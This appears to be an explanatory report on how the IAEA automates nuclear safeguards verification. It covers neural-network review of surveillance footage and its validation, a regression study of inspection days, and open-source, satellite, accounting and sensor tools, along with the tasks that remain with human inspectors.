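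Spot checks of this size work best against a persistent fault. If the software missed five events in every six-month period, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one within two years. But the timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel is three months, and a single missed removal has only a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five missed events in the first period, inspectors would need to check about 310 of the 689, which would use up much of the time saved.

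The sample should also include raw footage. If a cask passed outside the area that the software monitors, the software may never have recorded an event to discard. An inspector who watches all the pictures from a few randomly chosen days could still notice the cask.

### Why validation takes so long

States and operators treat pictures from inside nuclear plants as confidential. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020) records that the agency had no standard agreement with states on using surveillance data to develop algorithms. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues) adds that inspectorates cannot pay outside workers to label the pictures. Much of the labelling therefore falls to inspectors, whose time the software is meant to save. Workshop participants suggested letting inspectors label pictures during normal reviews,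 declassifying old footage and running field trials in willing states.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways NGMT reduces the labelling. In active learning, the program selects the pictures that would improve it most, typically those hardest for it to classify, and the user labels them. In label propagation, the program extends a label to similar pictures. This makes training faster but can also spread a wrong label, so testers still need a separate set of pictures that people have checked one by one.

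Computer-generated pictures can also help. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* presents Limbo, a collection of real and computer-generated pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Its developers made it because public pictures of these containers are rare. Computer-generated pictures are less useful for a final test, because the software may fail on something the simulation leaves out, such as condensation on a lens.

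The lack of examples of real diversions is harder to overcome than confidentiality. Inspectorates have footage of many declared cask transfers but almost none of fuel being diverted. Developers can train a network on the declared transfers, but a low miss rate on those doesn't show that it would detect a concealed one.

*AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) reports that Sandia National Laboratories trained an algorithm only on normal behaviour, so it needed no examples of diversion, and then passed the algorithm to the IAEA. One way to build such a detector is to have a network predict the next picture from the previous ones. The software then flags the real picture if it differs enough from the prediction.

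Anomaly detection has the opposite weakness to cask recognition. An undeclared transfer in an ordinary cask might look normal, so the anomaly detector could miss it. A cask detector should flag it, and the inspector would then find no matching declaration. The cask detector might miss fuel in an odd container, but that fuel might look abnormal to the anomaly detector. Inspectors therefore gain from using both, though this produces more false alarms. At the 2020 workshop, the machine-learning specialist Saimir Baci warned that algorithms have difficulty distinguishing a true anomaly from a harmless new routine, such as work with a new crane.

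Inspectorates could also stage diversions and count how many the software finds. They could do this at test sites such as Sandia's imitation fuel pool, or during training exercises for inspectors. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) ran newer image software overnight on footage from a training exercise and showed the participants the results on the last day. The software uses models trained on both pictures and text, so an inspector can search by typing a description of an object. The participants received it well, which is evidence that inspectors would like to use it, but not that it finds everything. Staged diversions are also a limited test, because the people who plan them may not think of what a real diverter would do.

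A network that works at one plant may not work at the next. The Joint Research Centre describes quick initial training on limited data, followed by lengthy testing with inspectors. Even after that testing, the network may start to miss movements without any visible error if the operator buys casks of a new design or changes the lighting. Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring software after deployment, for example by checking whether the distribution of its scores changes.

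Inspectors can also check which parts of a picture influenced the network's output, and some programs display those parts as a heat map. Anderson and colleagues describe a case where the heat maps were misleading. Researchers were using an image network to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a signal over time. The heat maps highlighted vertical stripes, as the experts had expected. But closer analysis showed that the network was classifying the spectrograms as "curtains", a category from the everyday photographs it was originally trained on.

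### An operator who knows what the software looks for

A miss rate measured on ordinary transfers applies only if the operator isn't trying to defeat the software. Suppose a detector misses 2% of ordinary movements, mostly in poor light or when equipment blocks the view. An operator who knew this could wait for such conditions, or create them, and would have much more than a 2% chance of going undetected. More tests on ordinary footage would not reveal this problem.

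The inspectorate can make evasion harder by keeping its thresholds, monitored areas and model details secret. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since an operator who works beside the cameras every day can guess much of what they are meant to detect. Running several search methods on the same footage helps more, because an operator would have to evade all of them.

Seals and radiation detectors offer better protection because they don't depend on how a cask looks. An operator who disguised a container would still have to open a seal or carry radioactive fuel past a detector. Participants at the 2020 workshop also discussed combining video with lasers and noise detectors.

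Multiplying the miss rates of these layers gives the chance that a removal escapes all of them only if their failures are unrelated. If the software missed 20% of removals and the radiation detector missed 10%, unrelated failures would mean that 2% escaped both. But a diverter would plan to defeat both at once, and a single power cut might disable both, so the real chance of escaping could be well above 2%.

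With random human checks, an operator who exploits a weakness in the software can't know in advance whether an inspector will look at that day's pictures. This works only if inspectors choose the days unpredictably and sometimes include days that the software marks as empty.

### What the public figures leave out

Neither the IAEA's 2021 score nor its 2024 comparison gives a miss rate for cask movements at the seven Canadian facilities where the agency has authorised the networks. The JRC announced the 98% reduction without naming the installation or giving the number of relevant events, misses and false alarms in its tests. The 2026 paper by Casado-Coscolla and colleagues presents results from a validation campaign at the inspectorates, which is the right kind of evidence for NGMT, but its abstract contains no numbers.

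The inspectorates have reason to be careful about what they publish, because a list of conditions in which the software fails would help someone trying to divert nuclear material. They could still publish the number of independent test events and the upper limit on the miss rate without identifying the missed events or the plants where they occurred.

It would also help to know how often inspectors miss removals when they work without the networks. Cui and colleagues describe manual review as slow and prone to error, so the software should be compared with manual review rather than held to perfection. An inspectorate could insert staged removals into real footage and have some inspectors review it with the networks and others with motion detection alone. If the first group found more of the removals, the software would have made review more reliable as well as faster, even if it missed some.

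## Has automation reduced the number of inspection days?

Faster image review saves an inspector's time, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of days inspectors spend at nuclear plants. That number rose unevenly between 1980 and 2022, even as the IAEA added cameras and data links. The agency also had more material and facilities to check, so automation may still have saved some days. The IAEA estimates that the saving is small, and the first statistical study to test for one, published in 2024, did not detect any. The study did find a large reduction from integrated safeguards, the lighter set of inspections for which some countries qualify.

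### What remote data was meant to save

The IAEA began remote data transmission in 1998. It expected to move some verification work from the plants to headquarters and to send inspectors into the field less often. It estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection (PDIs) in 2010.

That is a modest saving. The IAEA had 1,170 facilities and other locations under safeguards in 2010, according to its *Annual Report 2010* (2011), so it saved about one PDI for every four. If inspectors averaged 52 days a year in the field, as they did in 2023, 277 days would be a year's fieldwork for about five people. The estimate depends on how many visits inspectors would have made without the data, which nobody can observe.

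Remote transmission has since become routine in many countries. In 2022 the agency had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states, an average of about 56 per state. A single plant can produce many of these streams.

More data streams don't necessarily mean fewer inspection days, partly because of how the agency counts those days. Suppose an inspector spends six hours at a plant, two collecting camera data and four checking seals and counting fuel. If the cameras send their data to Vienna automatically, the visit takes four hours but still counts as one person-day of inspection (PDI). The count falls only if the agency can skip the visit, shorten it by a whole day or send a smaller team.

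Meanwhile, the number of locations under safeguards rose by 17% between 2010 and 2023, and the amount of nuclear material, measured in significant quantities, rose by 37%. The yearly number of inspections has been roughly level since the mid-2000s. Either much of the new material takes little extra work to verify, or inspections have become more efficient, possibly because of technology, a change in the inspection rules or both.

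### How integrated safeguards reduce visits

To qualify, a country first has to adopt the Additional Protocol. The agency then typically spends several years examining the country's nuclear activities more closely. If it concludes that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion"), it can apply integrated safeguards. The first countries reached this stage in 2001, and 69 had reached it by 2022.

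The savings come from inspecting less often, as with spent fuel at light water reactors. The agency normally aims to detect a diversion of this fuel within three months, which requires quarterly inspections. Under integrated safeguards, it can extend this timeliness goal to a year and inspect annually. It can accept later detection if it is confident that the country has no secret plant for separating plutonium from the fuel.

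Suppose two inspectors spend one day at a reactor on each visit. Quarterly inspections take eight person-days of inspection (PDIs) a year and an annual inspection takes two, so switching to annual inspections saves six. In a country with 20 such reactors, the switch would save 120 PDIs a year.

Published estimates of the real savings are in the hundreds of days. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the end of quarterly inspections had saved several hundred inspection days at light water reactors. In 2004, Xerri and Nackaerts put the total savings from integrated safeguards at around 5% of all PDIs, and around 20% for reactors and for plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel.

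Remote data transmission can make it less risky to inspect only once a year. If a camera fails in February and the next inspection is the following January, the agency could lose 11 months of the record. With remote transmission, staff in Vienna can notice the failure soon after it happens and send a technician. The IAEA lists early detection of such faults among the benefits of remote transmission, along with freeing inspectors from collecting the data.

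### What the 2024 study tested

The study uses yearly figures from the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements, from 1980, when the agency started to report PDIs consistently, to 2022. It analyzes them with linear regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes when another rises by one unit and the other factors in the model stay the same.

The model included three innovations that the author expected to reduce PDIs: integrated safeguards, remote data streams and spending from voluntary contributions. It also included four factors that should increase the workload, and the calendar year to account for general growth over time. The table gives the results of the full model.

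| Factor | Expected effect on PDIs | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| States under integrated safeguards | Decrease | About 176 fewer PDIs per additional state |
| Remote data streams | Decrease | About 2.5 more PDIs per additional stream |
| Spending from voluntary contributions | Decrease | No significant effect |
| States with an Additional Protocol | Increase | Increase per state, similar in size to the decrease from integrated safeguards |
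| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Increase | Increase |
| Significant quantities of material | Increase | No significant effect |
| Total number of facilities | Increase | No significant effect |

The author also tried simpler models. The first had the best score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra variable. It omitted only the total number of facilities, and the other results barely changed. For the simplest model, the author repeatedly removed the least significant variable and reran the regression until every remaining variable was significant. Only integrated safeguards, the Additional Protocol and the calendar year remained. Integrated safeguards were still associated with a sizeable reduction, but remote data streams were among the variables removed.

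As a check, the paper repeats the analysis with the number of inspections in place of PDIs. None of the three innovations had a significant effect once the model included the factors that increase the workload. Without those factors, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, and more data streams were again associated with slightly more inspections. These reduced models explained little of the variation from year to year. The Additional Protocol was associated with more PDIs but fewer inspections, possibly because inspections became longer or involved larger teams.

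### Why more data streams went with more inspection days

The result for remote data is hard to believe as a causal effect. At 2.5 PDIs each, 1,790 streams would have added about 4,500 PDIs a year, nearly a third of the 14,302 calendar days inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Sending data to Vienna gives inspectors no obvious reason to make thousands of extra visits.

The author suggests that inspectors may have used the time they saved for other necessary work in the field. This is plausible for an agency with a fixed staff and a growing workload. If remote data makes one visit unnecessary and the inspector goes to another plant instead, the agency verifies more with the same number of PDIs. The regression would show no reduction in PDIs, even though the technology had made the inspector more productive.

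The IAEA also tends to install remote equipment where it expects more work. For example, it plans to rely extensively on unattended measurement and remote transmission at a plant under construction in Japan that will make fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. When such a plant opens, the total numbers of data streams and inspections can both rise, even if the equipment greatly reduces the inspections needed there. The regression can adjust for the number of facilities, but not for how difficult each one is to inspect.

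The figure for integrated safeguards may also include some of the benefit of remote data. Suppose the agency installs remote transmission at ten reactors and is then willing to inspect them annually instead of quarterly, so PDIs fall from 80 to 20. The remote links may have been essential to that decision, but because the fall coincides with the move to integrated safeguards, the regression may attribute all of it to that move. The study did not test this explanation. The agency could also have moved to annual visits without remote links and collected the recordings once a year, though it would have risked longer gaps in the record.

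The data on remote transmission is also the weakest in the study. In some years the IAEA reported the number of facilities with remote systems, and in others the number of states with them or the number of individual systems. Where a figure was missing for a single year, the study used the average of the years before and after. It left longer gaps blank.

The result for voluntary contributions has similar problems. These contributions can't directly pay for inspections, so they affect PDIs only through things such as equipment, software and training, often years later. By the end of 2010, the IAEA had spent 18.2 million of the 39.5 million euros in voluntary funds available for safeguards that year. The model compares spending with PDIs in the same year, so it would largely miss the effect of a camera that reduces visits over the following decade.

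### Can each additional state really save 176 days?

It is credible that integrated safeguards reduce inspection days, because they replace several visits with one, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. If they saved 176 PDIs in each of the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022, the total would be more than 12,000 a year, and the agency would have needed almost twice as many inspection days without integrated safeguards. Xerri and Nackaerts give a far lower estimate of 5%, which would be about 700 days of the fieldwork in 2023. Their estimate is old, and more states have come under integrated safeguards since, but this could hardly explain the whole difference.

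Not every state could save 176 days. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 71 states for 2023, and it reports that 18 of them had a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, where inspectors already spend few days. A country with dozens of reactors could save far more, so the figure is at best an average over very different cases.

The study also has too few years of data to reliably separate the effects of the model's eight explanatory variables. It covers 43 years, but the agency used remote transmission in only the last 25 and integrated safeguards in only the last 22.

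This is especially true because the variables rose together. Suppose that every year the agency gains one state with an Additional Protocol and 40 data streams, and uses 100 more PDIs. The figures fit equally well if each state adds 100 PDIs and the streams add none, or if each stream adds 2.5 and the states add none. The real figures weren't perfectly correlated, so the regression was able to produce an answer, but a few unusual years could change it considerably. Including the calendar year in the model accounts only for steady growth, not a sudden increase.

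One such increase came from Iran. After the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency set up a dedicated office with more than 250 staff, most of them reassigned from elsewhere in the safeguards department. The model has no variable for this work. If Iran caused PDIs to rise in those years, the regression may have attributed part of the rise to another variable that was growing at the same time, such as data streams.

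The figure of 176 also depends on the baseline. In the model, adopting an Additional Protocol increases PDIs by about as much as integrated safeguards later reduce them, so for a country that has done both, the model predicts roughly as many PDIs as before it adopted the protocol. The 176 days are saved relative to the period of intensive inspection between the two changes, not relative to the old arrangement, although the agency has gained access and information it previously lacked.

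The author argues that the agency should receive temporary extra funding to reach the broader conclusion in more states. In 2022, 11 states with significant nuclear activities had an Additional Protocol but not yet this conclusion. At 176 PDIs per state, the agency would save about 1,900 a year, though this estimate shares all the weaknesses of the original figure. The agency also can't grant the conclusion merely to save labour, because the conclusion depends on what inspectors and analysts find in each country.

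In states that already have the conclusion, there may be little room to cut inspection days further. The IAEA recently revised its inspection plans for 45 of these states. It reports that the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few, with very little effect on the total. The agency wanted to stay within its existing resources. It now expects further efficiency to come from technology and better ways of choosing inspections at random.

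### Work that moves to headquarters

Some of the work no longer counted in PDIs is still done in Vienna. Suppose an inspector used to spend one day a month at a plant collecting and reviewing pictures. The plant now sends the pictures to Vienna, where the inspector reviews them in half a day and a technician spends a quarter of a day maintaining the data link. PDIs fall to zero, but total working time falls by only 25%. The agency also avoids the travel, which may matter more than the hours saved.

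Technicians who travel to a plant to install or repair cameras don't add to the PDI count either. To maintain the broader conclusion under integrated safeguards, analysts at headquarters must keep looking for signs of undeclared work in sources such as satellite images and trade data. The regression reflects the drop in reactor visits but not these analysts' hours.

A better study would record how many hours inspectors, technicians and analysts spend on individual plants before and after the agency installs remote equipment. It would compare those hours with the hours spent on similar plants that don't have the equipment yet. An inspectorate for an AI agreement could collect these figures from the start.

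### Where automation is saving time now

The clearest current time saving is in image review. The IAEA reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on this at facilities where it uses neural networks, but does not say how many hours are saved.

The IAEA and Canada are also trying to reduce fieldwork at CANDU reactors with more cameras and unattended monitoring. Transfers of spent fuel to dry storage are a promising target because they are slow, and an inspector who stays for a whole transfer uses several PDIs. In 2024 the IAEA wrote that the new equipment would make verification of these transfers more effective, while the presence of inspectors "may be reduced". By mid-2025 the agency had installed the cameras at only one site, so it is too early to expect a visible fall in the worldwide total of PDIs.

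Remote transmission is still spreading to individual plants. Besides the light water reactors in the United Arab Emirates, the IAEA has developed or improved procedures for using it routinely at light water reactors and a storage facility in Switzerland, and at one storage facility each in Mexico and Slovenia. At the Mexican and Slovenian facilities, it combines remote transmission with two containment and surveillance systems, so that one can preserve the record if the other fails. Storage facilities suit this approach because the material in them seldom moves.

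Inspectors and technicians used to check on site which cameras, seals and computers the IAEA had installed at each plant. Connected devices can now send their serial numbers to headquarters. The IAEA reports that this significantly reduces the effort of checking the inventory in the field, but again gives no number of days.

### What the equipment costs

Equipment that saves inspection days costs money to buy, install and maintain. Suppose a remote camera system costs 200,000 euros to install and 20,000 euros a year to maintain, and lasts ten years, for a total of 400,000 euros. If it saves six PDIs a year, each PDI saved costs about 6,700 euros. If it saves 20 a year, each costs 2,000 euros. The same system can therefore be good value at a plant that inspectors visit often but poor value at a store they visit once a year.

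The cost of an inspection day is harder to establish. In 2023 the regular safeguards budget came to about 11,300 euros for each calendar day inspectors spent in the field. But that budget also pays for headquarters staff, analysis and equipment, most of which the agency would still need if it made one fewer visit. Cutting one day would save much less than that, unless the agency could reduce its staff or use the inspector elsewhere.

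Maintenance is a substantial part of the cost. The IAEA attributes the high availability of its field equipment to spare capacity, modular design and preventive maintenance, so it has to buy extra devices and replace parts before they break. Installation also takes planning. In the year to June 2024, the IAEA was coordinating the installation of equipment with several linked systems at 18 facilities in nine states. National and regional authorities sometimes supply cameras and other hardware for systems they share with the IAEA, so its accounts don't show the full cost.

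Fewer inspection days may also save operators money, since during a visit they have to escort inspectors, provide administrative support and sometimes interrupt their work. These savings don't appear in PDIs or in the agency's budget, but they can give operators a reason to accept more cameras.

The IAEA depends on voluntary contributions for new equipment, which complicates the trade-off between equipment and inspectors. A donated camera may free inspectors for other work, but the agency may need another donation when the camera wears out. If the money doesn't arrive, the agency has to restore the visits the camera replaced or accept a gap in the record. The agency still wants to expand remote transmission, and its priorities for outside support include cameras that can withstand different climates and surveillance that doesn't rely on visible images. The safeguards department now requires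 an estimate of whole-life cost before it releases money from its asset-management programme, so that it doesn't take on equipment it can't afford to keep.

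## What else has the IAEA automated besides camera review?

The IAEA also uses software to collect news and research papers, compare satellite images, read paper documents and check accounts of nuclear material. In most of this work, the software collects, ranks or pre-fills information, and staff decide whether the result is right and whether it matters. Staff pay less attention to sensors that measure continuously, because they mainly look at the readings that seem unusual.

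### Making the data usable together

To compare a state's accounts with inspectors' measurements, an analyst needs both in compatible systems. The agency rebuilt its safeguards software between 2015 and 2018 in a project called MOSAIC. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes revamp of IT system*, the project cost 41 million euros, employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. These connected the planning, conduct and reporting of verification work.

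The work continued after 2018, and in January 2026 the IAEA was still working on SGLake, a secure platform to bring together data from its different sources. According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, information technology had overtaken safeguards equipment as the department's largest cost after staff.

### News, research papers and other open sources

Analysts look for signs of undeclared nuclear work in scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) say that the amount of information is overwhelming, and that the sources are in many languages and vary widely in reliability.

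The agency has stored this material since the mid-1990s in its Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, analysts searched the internet by hand, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to upload the files. A new version in 2018 automated much of the collecting and formatting (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). Analysts still decide whether an item is relevant, how to categorise it and who should receive it.

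Analysts also run their own searches for scientific papers, but these find only documents that contain the chosen words. A search for "centrifuge" would miss a paper that mentions only fast-spinning rotors. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency built prototypes of two machine-learning aids for OSIS. One ranks new documents by predicted relevance, and the other sorts documents by the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern. According to *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards*, US laboratories are developing related tools, including one that distinguishes between authors with similar names.

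Some of this work has moved beyond the prototype stage. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of an expert workshop, reports that AI was already helping to identify and prioritise open-source information. The agency has not published the miss rate of its ranking software, but an invented example shows why that rate matters.

Suppose OSIS collects 10,000 articles in a month, of which 50 matter. A classifier with 90% recall flags 45 of the 50. If its precision is 15%, it flags 300 articles in total. The analyst reads these 300 instead of all 10,000, rejects 255 and never sees the five articles that matter but weren't flagged. At three minutes an article, the reading takes 15 hours instead of 500.

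Because the classifier ranks the articles, the analyst can also read further down the list. If the next 900 articles contain three of the missing five, the analyst would spend another 45 hours reading and still miss two. Random checks would help even less than in the camera example. Reading 300 articles at random from the 9,700 below the original cut-off would give about a 15% chance of finding any of the five.

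Losing five articles does little harm if others report the same facts, but it could do a lot if the only public trace of a secret plant is one paper in a language the classifier handles badly. One of the agency's priorities for 2026 is to process multilingual information better, including on its secure network, which has no outside connection.

False information is a different problem, because a classifier that judges only relevance would put a convincing fake about a secret enrichment plant near the top of the list. Parada and colleagues warn that generative AI makes such fakes easier to produce, so analysts have to check the source as well as the subject. In 2018, Skoeld and colleagues had already asked how far the agency could automate before its collection became less reliable.

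### Satellite images

The agency acquired 556 commercial satellite images in 2017 and more than three times as many in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei explain in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that analysts use the images to check what states declare, plan inspections, monitor known sites and look for undeclared ones. Unlike surveillance cameras, satellites can photograph places where the agency has no access.

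Change-detection software can help analysts by comparing two images of the same site from different dates, pixel by pixel or object by object, and marking differences such as a new building. Like motion detection in camera review, it can also flag irrelevant changes, such as snow, crops and longer shadows. The analyst has to work out whether a new building is a warehouse or something the state should have declared.

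*The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) lists satellite change detection among the methods the agency was developing. Machine learning might filter out the harmless changes. The paper also describes software that compares particles from environmental samples with a global sample database, which could help analysts recognise where a particle came from.

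Training data is again the main difficulty. Satellite images are plentiful, but few show secret nuclear sites, and experts have to label the relevant features by hand. Participants in the 2025 workshop recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, because a model that does well on ordinary images may do badly on nuclear sites.

Analysts also have to consider whether an image is authentic. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that hid a government headquarters in aerial photographs by covering it with trees and fields. They suggest that AI could help detect such alterations, but a state could also use AI to make better ones. Comparing images from different satellite companies would make a forgery harder to sustain.

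### Declarations on paper

Some of the reports and declarations that states send the IAEA still arrive on paper. In the year to June 2025, the agency introduced what it calls intelligent document processing to reduce manual typing. Software of this kind recognises the characters on a scanned page, identifies which numbers are weights and which are dates, and puts each in the right database field. Someone then needs to check the entries, because a misread digit could make it look as if material is missing.

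The agency's priorities for 2026 still include better character recognition and processing documents in diverse formats, so the software evidently can't handle everything it receives. Electronic filing avoids this problem, and by mid-2025, 127 states had joined a secure web portal that the agency launched in 2017.

The numbers still need analysis once they are in a database. The IAEA has advertised for someone to compile and analyse states' reports and identify discrepancies or points to follow up (*Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations) (P2)*, 2026).

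### Accounts for powders, liquids and gas

At plants that handle material in bulk, the agency's statistical evaluation starts with opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. The result, called material unaccounted for, is zero if nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 517 kg. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, chance alone would produce an apparent loss at least this large about 7% of the time, which is too often to conclude that anyone took the material.

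If the same thing happens four years in a row, 12 kg are unaccounted for. If the errors are random and unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the four years is 4 kg. An apparent loss of 12 kg would then arise by chance only about once in 700 cases. But if the error comes from a scale that is wrong in the same direction every year, the errors don't cancel, so the standard deviation is 8 kg and the evidence is no stronger than after the first year. The software can do both calculations, but someone has to find out which assumption fits the plant.

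An operator could make the books balance by reporting a closing stock of 520 kg, so the evaluation also compares the declared values with the inspectors' measurements.

This work is routine and relies mainly on conventional statistics. According to a vacancy notice, ingo.work's *Statistical Data Analyst (P3)* (2026), analysts check data quality, follow up discrepancies and improve the models. Machine learning has a supporting role. Schneeweiss and colleagues report that the agency uses it to generate realistic simulated accounts, which outside researchers can use to develop statistical methods.

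Better software can't overcome the limits of measurement at a very large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The agency therefore also measures material while it is being processed. For the mixed-oxide fuel plant under construction in Japan, it has prepared four unattended systems that measure the material in its different forms as it moves through production.

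### A robot for spent fuel pools

Spent fuel makes the water around it glow blue with Cherenkov light. Inspectors can use the glow to verify the fuel, traditionally by looking through a special viewer from a bridge above the pool. The work is slow and exposes them to radiation.

The Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device propels itself across the surface of the pool and photographs the glow from the fuel below. The agency announced the first successful field test in 2022 and authorised the device in the year to June 2025. Inspectors have since used it at several facilities. It can also reach fuel in covered pools, where a person has no clear view.

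The agency authorised the robot to detect partial defects, which are assemblies with some of their fuel rods removed. This is harder than counting assemblies, because the assembly is still in place and the remaining rods still glow. The robot is only partly autonomous, and staff must still attend, though for less time than before. An Australian support programme has developed software to help it work more independently.

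### A chatbot for staff

By mid-2025 the safeguards department had also introduced a chatbot based on a large language model. The model runs offline on the agency's own computers, so staff can use it without sending confidential information to an outside company. The agency says the chatbot is for administrative support and automating internal processes.

Such models sometimes give plausible but false answers. The 2025 workshop summary treats these errors as inevitable, so a person still has to check what the chatbot produces. For questions that depend on specialised documents, the summary recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a document library and gives them to the model with the question. The user can compare the answer with the cited passages, and the agency can update the library without retraining the model. This makes errors less likely,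 but the search may still find the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.

An invented sentence in an assessment of a country's nuclear programme could do much more damage than an error in a meeting summary, which is usually easy to correct. The workshop suggested considering smaller, more transparent models for classifying texts.

### Sensors that people check mainly when something looks wrong

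Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium flows through the pipes as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and a monitor on a pipe can measure the uranium-235 share continuously. A detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, while pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas is in the pipe. The monitor calculates the share from these readings.

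The agency began using a monitor of this kind at Natanz in Iran in 2016. But in January 2026 it was still seeking outside support to detect highly enriched uranium in real time at plants declared to produce only low-enriched uranium, and to measure gas flow without disturbing production.

A monitor that takes hourly readings produces 8,760 a year. Inspectors can look at trends and spot-check readings, but they have little reason to study one that matches the declaration. If a monitor reads too low, it raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to look. An analyst can more easily notice when software ranks articles badly, because the analyst reads the items at the top of the list.

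If the pressure sensor reads 20% too high, the monitor overestimates the amount of gas and underestimates the enrichment, so uranium enriched to 6% appears as 5%. An alarm set at 5.5% would not go off. The agency's availability figures might not reveal the fault, because the monitor is still running. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor would not detect gas that flows through a different pipe.

Independent measurements can expose such faults. Inspectors take samples of the gas and can analyse them at the plant with an instrument called COMPUCEA instead of shipping them to a laboratory. The United States has also given the agency an unattended system that measures the enrichment and quantity of uranium-235 in the cylinders entering and leaving a plant. If the pipe monitor shows 5% enrichment and the product cylinder measures 6%, inspectors know that at least one instrument is wrong or the gas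 took another route.

Laser curtains at storage facilities also raise an alarm when someone or something enters a protected area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask separately. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed them at five facilities in four states. The absence of an alarm is useful evidence only if the curtain would have detected an intrusion, which inspectors can test by deliberately entering the area.

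How quickly someone must respond depends on whether inspectors can still verify the material later. Finland is building an underground repository for spent fuel, and inspectors could hardly measure an assembly again once it is buried there. The agency and the European Commission have built a first prototype of a system that analyses data from such sites in near real time. It extends an existing review package, which the agency authorised at more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. If the new system works as intended, inspectors could investigate a gap in the record while they can still reach the fuel.

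## Which tasks stayed with inspectors, and why?

People still install and service the equipment, take samples, check buildings against their declared design and visit places where a state has declared nothing. They also question operators about anomalies, weigh the evidence and draw the safeguards conclusion about each state. Robots could take over more of the physical work, and AI could do much more of the analysis. But the agency would still need the right to enter buildings, and a state accused of cheating will want an institution rather than a program to be accountable for the finding.

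### Work at declared sites

Technicians travel to nuclear plants to install cameras, seals and detectors, and they return on a schedule to service them. They also need to look around while they are there. If the operator has put up scaffolding that blocks half the view of a pool, the camera will keep working normally, so someone has to notice and move the camera. Better designs save some of this work. Inspectors used to send passive seals back to headquarters to find out whether anyone had opened them. The IAEA is now replacing these with seals that an inspector can verify at the plant, though the inspector still has to travel there.

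Inspectors collect environmental samples as well as samples of the nuclear material itself. An inspector typically wipes a surface with a cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. The cloth may pick up particles too small to see that can reveal what people did in the room long ago. The agency's laboratory near Vienna shares the analysis with 26 other laboratories, some of which are learning to determine a uranium particle's age. The inspector has to avoid contaminating the cloth, because a particle carried in from another plant could look like evidence of secret work.

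Inspectors also compare a building with the design the state submitted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, says this check, called design information verification, should confirm that the submission is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility. At a reprocessing plant, an inspector might follow a pipe from room to room and find a branch that isn't on the drawings. An operator could use such a branch to draw off plutonium solution before it reaches the measuring tank, and every instrument downstream would still give a correct reading.

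Inspectors check facilities during construction because a pipe is hard to inspect once builders have covered it in concrete. The agency is already checking the main process building of the mixed-oxide fuel plant in Japan, which the builders expect to finish in March 2028. It does the same at the underground repository in Finland.

When something doesn't fit, an inspector has to ask the operator about it. If a swab from a workshop contains enriched uranium and the state has declared only natural uranium there, the operator might say the workshop bought a used machine from abroad. The inspector can then ask for the import papers, swab the machine separately and find out whether the seller ever handled uranium of that enrichment. Checks like these may expose a false explanation by turning up new contradictions, but only if the inspector thinks of the right next question.

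### Places nobody declared

Monitoring declared material reveals little about undeclared work, as became clear in Iraq in 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check declared reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists had worked in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter, so more cameras above the declared fuel would have recorded nothing unusual.

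Inspectors found the first evidence in North Korea at a declared site, the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Samples they took there in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. The agency can request a special inspection when the information from a state isn't adequate for its task. In 1993 it requested one at two places where it suspected the waste from the plutonium separation was stored, and North Korea refused. Cameras could not have recorded the unreported separation, because it happened before inspectors arrived.

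The agency responded with some tools that its existing agreements already allowed, including environmental samples and satellite images. Others required new legal authority, which states grant through the Additional Protocol. The most important of these is complementary access, the right to visit places beyond those the agency inspects routinely, often at a day's notice or less. In 2018 inspectors made 183 such visits, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These were about 6% of the 3,011 field verifications that year, but they covered places where the agency had no cameras.

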